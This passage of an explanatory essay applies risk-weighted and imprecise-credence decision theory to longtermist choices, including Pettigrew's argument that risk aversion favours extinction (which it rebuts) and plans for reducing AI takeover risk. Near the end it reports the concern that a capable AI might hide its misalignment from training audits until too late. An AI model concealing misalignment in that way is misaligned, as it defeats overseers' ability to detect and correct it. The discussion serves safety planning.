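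where p is the probability of the better one. If R(p) is simply p, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person might use R(p) = p², which lowers the weight of a 60% chance to 0.36. Preventing extinction is then worth −60 + 0.36 × 160 = −2.4, institutions are worth 10 + 0.36 × 30 = 20.8, and aid is still worth 5. The donor should improve institutions, and preventing extinction now looks slightly worse than doing nothing. It would overtake institutions only at a credence above about 73%.

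Unlike maximin, the theory takes account of probabilities, and it lets people care about how an option's outcomes are spread out. But it can also lead them to refuse free information or useful abilities. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) gives a deliberately unrealistic example with two planets, ours and one where a civilisation will arise. There is a 30% chance that both civilisations would become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both would become utopias, worth 100 each. With R(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a risk-averse person would rather have no civilisation there.

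If humanity dies out now, the gamble on the other planet's future remains, with a risk-weighted value of −2. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of finding a way to prevent the other civilisation before dying out itself. Waiting therefore gives a 15% chance of a dystopia on the other planet, a 50% chance of no civilisation on either planet, and a 35% chance of a utopia on the other planet. The risk-weighted value of waiting is −15.5, much worse than dying out now, even though waiting only adds a chance to remove a gamble that the same person thinks is not worth taking. This happens because the new middle outcome, no civilisation, takes more weight away from the utopia than from the dystopia.

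### Whether risk aversion favours extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to challenge longtermists who value the future by its total happiness minus its total suffering. He considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. In the best and the worst, ten billion people live at any given time for a billion years. The last column below gives the weights for R(p) = p^1.5. A person with this function would value Sheila's even chance of 100 species at about 35.

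| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the miserable future ends up with nearly five times as much weight. The happy future's weight falls sharply because it is the best case and very improbable, while the miserable future's weight rises by half.

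Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, making the other three futures proportionally more likely. The donation's expected value is about a billion happy years. On the risk-averse calculation, it gains about 6 million through the two better futures and loses about 15 million through the miserable one. A donation that made a painless extinction more likely by the same amount would reverse these gains and losses. Moderately risk-averse people with these values should therefore prefer extinction to come sooner.

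Pettigrew also argues that this applies to everyone. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a dangerous slope. Their leader must decide whether to continue up, and she can't ask the others. Five would accept the risk of serious injury and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that anyone who makes a risky choice for others should give extra weight to the most cautious of them. Since most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a donor who likes risk should choose cautiously on their behalf.

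Buchak's own principle is stricter. According to Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak thinks people should be highly risk-avoidant by default when their decisions mainly affect future individuals. Pettigrew objects that her principle would forbid taking a risk on an acquaintance's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would reject it.

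Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to act on his conclusion. He says he does not know what to make of it, and hopes it will lead people to think harder about risk. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the values or the decision theory that led to it. A person with these weights would instead prefer to prevent extinction if art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one any worse.

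Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply more directly that someone who mainly fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Moving a given amount of probability from misery to a happy or middling future is better than moving it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. The risk-averse choice in the donor's table was also to improve institutions.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that hastening extinction would reduce the risk of misery. A voluntary end to humanity would require everyone to stop having children, which is very unlikely. Any realistic attempt would involve violence or disaster, and the survivors might be left with a ruined climate, hostile governments or AI systems that had taken power from them. Pettigrew's practical conclusion follows only if there is a painless method that lowers the chance of misery, as his calculation assumes.

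His argument about other people's attitudes is weaker still. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the lead climber should turn back because she must not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This requirement would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general.

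Deferring to the people affected raises a further problem when a choice affects who will exist. In one of their examples, a woman can have a child in her twenties who would grow up cautious, and whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. Or she can have a different child in her thirties who would grow up to love risk, and who would certainly have a satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude favours having waited, and the risk-loving child's favours having taken the gamble, so whichever child she has, deferring to that child implies that she should have made the other choice. *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a forum discussion of Pettigrew's paper, likewise accepts his conclusion for people who are sufficiently risk-averse but rejects it for everyone else.

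### Doing without a single best guess

All the calculations with credences so far have used one number for each hypothesis. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton asks readers to imagine a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that precision silly, and anyone who does already accepts that evidence can be too vague to support an exact probability. The remaining question is how vague it is in each case.

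The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that people often have no good reason to settle on a best guess. One of his examples is whether a pause in AI development would lower existential risk. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, but it might also restrain only the careful developers, or lead to a sudden jump in AI abilities when it ended. Even after much thought, someone may be unable to say that a pause is more likely to help than to harm, or that the two are equally likely.

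A small piece of new evidence can show the difference between thinking help and harm are equally likely and having no answer about which is more likely. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause. If someone thought help and harm were exactly equally likely, another 6,000 signatures should make them think one is more likely than the other, provided the signatures were evidence either way. DiGiovanni thinks someone who is deeply unsure could reasonably remain unsure after seeing them.

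We can represent such a person's beliefs by a range of credences. If the donor's credence in the favourable future is anywhere from 40% to 70%, the expected values at the two ends are:

| Credence in favourable future | Preventing extinction | Improving institutions | Immediate aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 22 | 5 |
| 70% | 52 | 31 | 5 |

Funding institutions is better at one end of the donor's range of credences and funding extinction prevention is better at the other, so the donor can't rank them. DiGiovanni starts from maximality, a rule that excludes an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value at every credence in the range. Funding institutions is better than immediate aid in both futures, so the rule excludes aid and permits the other two.

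Averaging across the range is one way to restore a single answer, but DiGiovanni objects that the evidence doesn't determine which method of averaging to use. The midpoint between 40% and 70% is 55%, which narrowly favours preventing extinction. Averaging the odds against a favourable future instead (1.5 to 1 at 40% and about 0.43 to 1 at 70%) gives a credence of about 51%, which favours institutions.

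A range of credences settles a wager when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. For the foundation's food reserves, the threshold was a one-in-six credence in war, so a range of 10% to 30% would leave that choice open. With the larger gain that lowered the threshold to 2%, every credence in the range would favour the reserves. High stakes can therefore settle a wager even when credences are vague, as long as it is clear which action the stakes favour.

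That is often unclear for the long run. Suppose the donor also thinks that improving institutions could be worth anything from −40 to 10 in the unfavourable future, because a tyrant might take them over. At a 40% credence, the expected value of this work could be as low as −8, and the donor could no longer rule out immediate aid. Aid also has uncertain long-run effects. Mogensen has argued that bednets may increase population growth, which would affect natural resources, wild animals, innovation and extinction risk in ways that nobody knows how to add up.

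DiGiovanni thinks this uncertainty is so severe that impartial concern for all consequences gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. Philosophers call this cluelessness. More research may not end it. Even if the donor narrowed the range from 40–70% to 45–65%, they still couldn't rank extinction prevention and institutions. DiGiovanni thinks people can still choose on other grounds, such as honesty, compassion or a duty to help end present atrocities, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

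### Whether imprecise credences leave any guidance

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people would always have exact probabilities. In his example, someone is offered two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if some hypothesis is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone whose credence in the hypothesis ranges from 10% to 80% could find it permissible to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so miss the guaranteed $5. The natural answer is to treat the two bets as a single decision, since taking both is better than refusing both at every credence.

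Another reply is that some forecasters who give exact probabilities about world politics do better than chance. Their success is a good reason not to be too vague about next year's elections, but it is weaker evidence about the distant future. Tarsney notes that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance over about five years, though it stayed significantly above it. He knows of no large collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

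In August 2026, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen judged a competition for critiques of the argument for cluelessness. According to the *Results*, it drew 76 essays but did not significantly change the judges' minds. Magnus Vinding, one of the winners, objected that under maximality a single outlying credence can eliminate an otherwise clear preference. He proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option, for example by dividing the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by half the combined width of those ranges.

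In the donor's original table, the midpoint is 28 for preventing extinction and 26.5 for institutions. Vinding's formula gives 1.5/28.5, or about 0.05, a very slight preference for preventing extinction. The score for institutions over aid is 4.8. This seems a sensible description of the case, but a slight preference depends on exactly where the range of credences ends. If the lowest credence were 35% instead of 40%, the midpoints would be 24 and 25.75, and institutions would be preferred. DiGiovanni's evidence for a range may be too vague to choose between 35% and 40%.

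*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, another essay from the competition, gives a more damaging reply to DiGiovanni, which accepts imprecise credences and adds a third option. It describes a hypothesis whose probability could be anywhere from below 1% to above 99%. One action saves 100 lives if the hypothesis is true, a second saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither of the first two beats the third at every credence. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability, which is a clear reason to prefer the coin toss to saving one life.

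The same reasoning can rule out a poor compromise. Suppose a half-measure gains 60 in the favourable future and loses 30 in the unfavourable one. If the only alternatives are the other three projects, maximality permits it, because it beats preventing extinction at a credence of 40% and institutions at 70%. But choosing between those two by coin toss gives an average of 70 in the favourable future and −25 in the unfavourable one, which is better in both, so even a clueless donor has a reason to reject the half-measure.

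This method is harder to use outside such examples, because people would have to know which actions are not best at any reasonable credence. The essay's author proposed comparing an action with slight variations of it, such as giving a cent more or less, but later conceded that this test doesn't work. One of the judges also objected that being best at some credence is very weak support for an action that may be terrible at others. Preventing extinction is the donor's best option at a credence of 70%, but at 40% it is worth less than immediate aid. The coin toss gives the donor a reason to avoid the half-measure, but not to choose preventing extinction over institutions.

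## Dividing effort among favourable and unfavourable scenarios

A donor who can't rank preventing extinction against improving institutions might be tempted to fund both. Splitting effort can also be right for someone with exact credences, depending on how quickly extra work on each scenario becomes less useful.

### When to split

Suppose a foundation faces two scenarios and has the same leverage in both. The favourable one has a probability of 0.3 and stakes of 10, and the unfavourable one has a probability of 0.7 and stakes of 3. A unit of effort is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 if aimed at the favourable scenario and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 if aimed at the unfavourable one. If returns are constant, the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first, so the foundation should put all its effort into the favourable scenario.

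Returns usually diminish, because people tend to do the most useful work first. With logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt thinks are typical of a research field, each doubling of effort brings the same gain. If P is the probability of a scenario, S its stakes and x the effort devoted to it, the total value is

$$\sum_i P_i S_i \ln x_i$$

and one more unit of effort on scenario i adds about P_i S_i / x_i. The foundation should keep moving effort towards whichever scenario has the higher figure until the figures are equal. Each scenario then gets a share of

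$$\frac{P_i S_i}{\sum_j P_j S_j}$$

The favourable scenario gets 3/5.1 of the effort, or about 59%, and the unfavourable one gets about 41%.

The exact split matters less than one might expect. An even split does as much good as the best split would with a 1.6% smaller budget, and putting 80% into the favourable scenario does as much good as the best split would with a budget about 11% smaller.

The rule fails for work that achieves nothing below a certain size. If each project needs eight people, a group of ten should fully staff one project. The logarithm also implies that the first small amount of effort on any scenario is extremely valuable, which is rarely true. A scenario with a very low probability and modest stakes may therefore deserve no effort.

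### What one person should do

One person usually adds so little to a field that the returns to their own work are roughly constant. They therefore don't need to divide their own time between favourable and unfavourable scenarios in the proportions that would be ideal for the whole field, and should instead ask which scenarios the field gives too little effort.

If 80 people already work on the favourable scenario and 20 on the unfavourable one, the next person is worth 3/80, or 0.0375, in the first and 2.1/20, or 0.105, in the second. They should work on the unfavourable scenario, even though less than half of the total effort should go to it. The next 35 newcomers should do the same, after which the field will have reached the right balance.

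Some work helps in both scenarios. With the same numbers, it is the best choice if it is at least 74% as effective in each as work designed for that scenario alone. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends four kinds of work on this basis: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. Any of them could improve the odds without the others. The essay notes that people concerned about existential risk have paid little attention to standards and security, and that many of them think careful AI projects do more harm than good.

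Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* likewise focuses on strategies that an AI company could use in many scenarios. Another approach is to plan for each scenario separately. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher for considering four possible futures and how to reach a good outcome in each.

### Greenblatt's plans for AI risk

AI risk is a useful example because several people have published estimates for it. For people who want humans to stay in control, a favourable scenario is one in which governments and companies make a serious effort to prevent an AI takeover. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts scenarios by how much political will there is.

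| Plan | Political will | Room for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company has little support | Whatever the team can do with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

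Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, given how likely the scenarios are and how much risk remains in each. This makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. He thinks the main task under Plan E is to increase political will.

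Newer estimates allow a rough check of that advice. In July 2026, Greenblatt and five others published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. It labels its plans with similar letters, although its Plan B involves sabotaging Chinese AI projects. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reports a comparison by Eli Lifland, one of *AI 2040*'s six authors. The first column of figures below gives the range of probabilities that five authors assign to each plan happening, and the next two give Lifland's estimates of the outcomes if it does.

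| Plan | Credence | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Share of a small push's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% | 11% |
| B: sabotage | 8–15% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% | 24% |
| C: a company slows down | 10–20% | 40% | 20% | 19% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% | 30% |

The last column applies the logistic curve to these figures. It assumes that a small push shifts the log odds of avoiding takeover equally under every plan, and that a future saved by the push is as likely to be great as any other future without a takeover under that plan. The effect under each plan is then proportional to

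$$\text{credence} \times \text{risk of takeover} \times \text{chance of a great future}$$

If we take the midpoint of each range as the credence, Plans C+, C and D account for nearly three-quarters of the effect. If returns are logarithmic, the percentages are also a rough guide to how a whole field should divide its effort. Lifland says he is very unsure of his precise figures, but Plan A would have to be several times as likely as he estimates before it took the largest share.

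The case for focusing on Plans C and D is stronger because they would receive relatively little safety work. Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of it under Plan D and a million under Plan A, so an extra year of research would make a far larger proportional difference under Plan D. Most research that would be useful only under Plan A can wait, because that plan would provide the time and people to do it. The exception is work that helps make the agreement behind Plan A possible, which has to be done beforehand.

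### Changing which scenario happens

Greenblatt's scenarios differ in how much political will there is, which people can influence. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* objects that his framework treats political will as fixed, when raising it may be the best thing to do.

By 2026 he had raised his estimate of takeover risk under Plan A from 7% to about 19%, while leaving Plan D at 45%, and he thought Plan D was 28% likely. Reducing the risk under Plan D by one percentage point would therefore reduce the overall risk by 0.28 points. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce it by 0.26 points, compared with 0.38 under his earlier estimate. Because 0.28 and 0.26 are so close, the choice depends mostly on whether it is easier to make a race (Plan D) one point safer or an agreement (Plan A) one point more likely.

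The essay argues that too few people work on advocacy. It discloses a conflict of interest, since it was written by the head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers. It cites an estimate of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and suggests a ratio closer to one to one, or even three advocates to one researcher. Under the allocation rule, the present ratio would be right if research were 3.6 times as important as advocacy. If the two were equally important, the next advocate would do 3.6 times as much good as the next researcher.

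But advocacy may be hard to do well. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and it concludes that single meetings with officials achieve almost nothing. Bad advocacy could also make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in poor rules. These are reasons to expect slower progress than the ratio alone suggests.

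Political will had grown somewhat by 2026. About 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed very capable AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023. According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in late July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2040*, told a Senate subcommittee that companies should be more transparent and should spend much less of their computing power on automating AI research.

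Letters and hearings require little of politicians, so they are weak evidence that governments will accept an agreement that demands major sacrifices. If these events are one and a half times as likely in a world heading for Plan A as in one that is not, they should raise a 9% credence in Plan A to about 13%, or to about 23% if they are three times as likely. A law that slowed a company down would be much stronger evidence.

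### Planning for the favourable case

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a verified agreement between two governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the proposal as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

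In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it happens, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. When asked why anyone should write such a detailed plan, he compares it to preparing for war, because wars never go as planned but armies that haven't planned tend to lose.

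Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, adds in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that major political changes happen in crises, when people use whatever plan is ready. Writing a plan in advance takes modest effort and is a bet on a favourable future. If there is a 10% chance of a crisis that makes leaders willing to negotiate, and a finished plan raises the chance of an agreement in that crisis from 20% to 30%, writing the plan makes an agreement one percentage point more likely overall. By Greenblatt's figures, that would reduce takeover risk by 0.26 percentage points.

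The usual objection to Plan A is that too many unlikely things have to go right. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who had this reaction at first but later decided that it mainly showed how hard the problem is. Greenblatt answers that an incomplete or badly run version would still help, because verification and openness do a good deal on their own. If he is right, the plan depends on fewer conditions than its storyline suggests.

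Alexander says the scenario assumes good decisions by the United States but lets other countries act in their own interests. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, calls this selective optimism and says it is hard to tell which parts readers should aim for and which are there for realism. A reader of the announcement commented that politicians may not connect AI with China at all, and that a government that came to fear superintelligence might simply take over the AI companies.

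Other critics doubt that the plan would work even if governments adopted it. Nate Soares of MIRI expects researchers working with AI systems to settle on wrong answers about alignment. He still sees some value in trying, because the attempt might convince leaders to switch to "Plan S", an indefinite halt. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to a halt but predicts that it would eventually break down.

A breakdown of Plan A could also be dangerous. Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so a later race might be much faster than one today. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Suppose the risk of takeover is 45% in a race today, 10% if an agreement holds and 70% if it collapses. The agreement is then safer than racing if its chance of collapse is below about 58%. If a race today carried a risk of only 10%, the agreement could not lower the risk, and its collapse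 would raise it. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that this worry assumes speed is a major cause of the risk, when what people have learned about alignment by then may matter more. The plan calls for destroying the new computing capacity if the agreement fails, which would help only if both sides did it.

In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, the engineer Eric Drexler gives a more general reason to study favourable futures. He observes that avoiding disaster may require several unprecedented successes. Any scenario that contains several of them looks unrealistic, so people pay little attention to the only scenarios in which things go well. He recommends starting from success and working backwards to what it requires. He also recommends planning each part on the assumption that the others succeed, since work on that part would otherwise be wasted.

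Drexler also thinks solving one problem can make the others easier. AI that people can steer might help to secure software and stabilise an arms race. If steerable AI is 30% likely, and achieving it would give each of the other two problems an independent 70% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all three is about 15%. Someone who forgot that AI could help, and so gave the other two only a 10% chance each, would arrive at 0.3%.

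Drexler's claim that debating the odds is pointless goes too far. The odds of steering superintelligence matter a great deal to someone choosing between preparing for it and trying to stop anyone from building it. He sets that choice aside by holding that either superintelligence can be steered or nothing else matters, which leaves out futures in which governments prevent it. People also need the odds to decide how much effort to put into favourable futures. But if those futures really are neglected, one more person may do more good by studying them, even if they are fairly unlikely.

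### When the assumptions change

In 2023, after years of technical alignment research, MIRI began to prioritise policy and communications over research and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It still thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and had become more pessimistic about it. But the release of ChatGPT had made the public and governments much more willing to discuss extinction, so an agreement seemed less unlikely.

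Such a change can reverse a choice. Suppose, for example, that a year of research is worth 1 unit, and a year of campaigning is worth 20 if governments are ready to listen and nothing otherwise. Campaigning is better if the chance that they are ready is above 5%. An organisation that raised its estimate from 2% to 10% should switch, even if it still expected governments to ignore it. The switch could backfire if the organisation had little political influence and its example discouraged others from doing research. It also requires staff who are good at policy work, and MIRI had hired many of its people for other skills.

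Anthropic tried to prepare for several scenarios at once, which it divided into three groups in 2023. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods would be largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In intermediate ones, catastrophe was a real possibility, and avoiding it would take a great deal of scientific and engineering work. In pessimistic ones, the safety problem was essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's job would be to show this and warn the world. For the case where alignment is solvable but won't happen without special effort, *Different senses of alignment by default* recommends more research funding, regulation, and laws that make companies pay for more of the harm they risk.

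A 2025 proposal on Anthropic's alignment blog describes how a developer might move from one group to another. The developer audits an AI system repeatedly during training and, if it finds signs of misalignment, returns to an earlier stage and tries again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer changes plans and tries to explain why alignment seems intractable. The lifeboat's crew needed a stopping rule like this before they started rowing. The rule only works if the audits can detect misalignment, and Kokotajlo argues that a capable system might hide its misalignment until it was too late. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so the company's leadership now publicly favours slower progress as well as safety research.

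### Planning for an early or a late date

People also have to divide their effort between scenarios in which very capable AI arrives soon and those in which it takes decades. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Someone who puts the chance at only 20% may still want to plan for automation that early, because the danger may be greater and fewer people will have prepared.

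The case against favouring early dates is that many projects, such as training students, take time. Forethought adds that a later date lets people build up more resources before the critical period.

Suppose a year of direct safety work is worth 6 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, while a year of training others is worth 0 if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. With a 20% credence in the early date, direct work is worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 and training is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Training is better, even though direct work has three times as much effect in the early scenario as in the late one. Direct work is better if the credence in an early date is above 25%, so someone who shares Kokotajlo's estimate should do direct work.

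This threshold depends on how useful the direct work remains if AI comes late. If the work were worth nothing then, the threshold would rise from 25% to 40%. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at early dates to carry over fairly well to later ones, and better than the reverse. That favours planning for early dates when the options otherwise look equal. The commenter mainly doubts this for people who work on the quality of the future, since they may have more influence if AI comes late.

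Waiting can be a sensible way to prepare for the late scenario. A donor can save money, and a researcher who finds in 2030 that the critical period is still far off can start a slower project then. Training and institution-building are harder to postpone because they take years to produce results.

Even people with the same credences should therefore make different choices. An engineer on an AI company's safety team can do a lot in the next two years and should probably plan mainly for an early date. A secondary-school student can do little by then and will usually do more good by preparing for a date after they finish their training.
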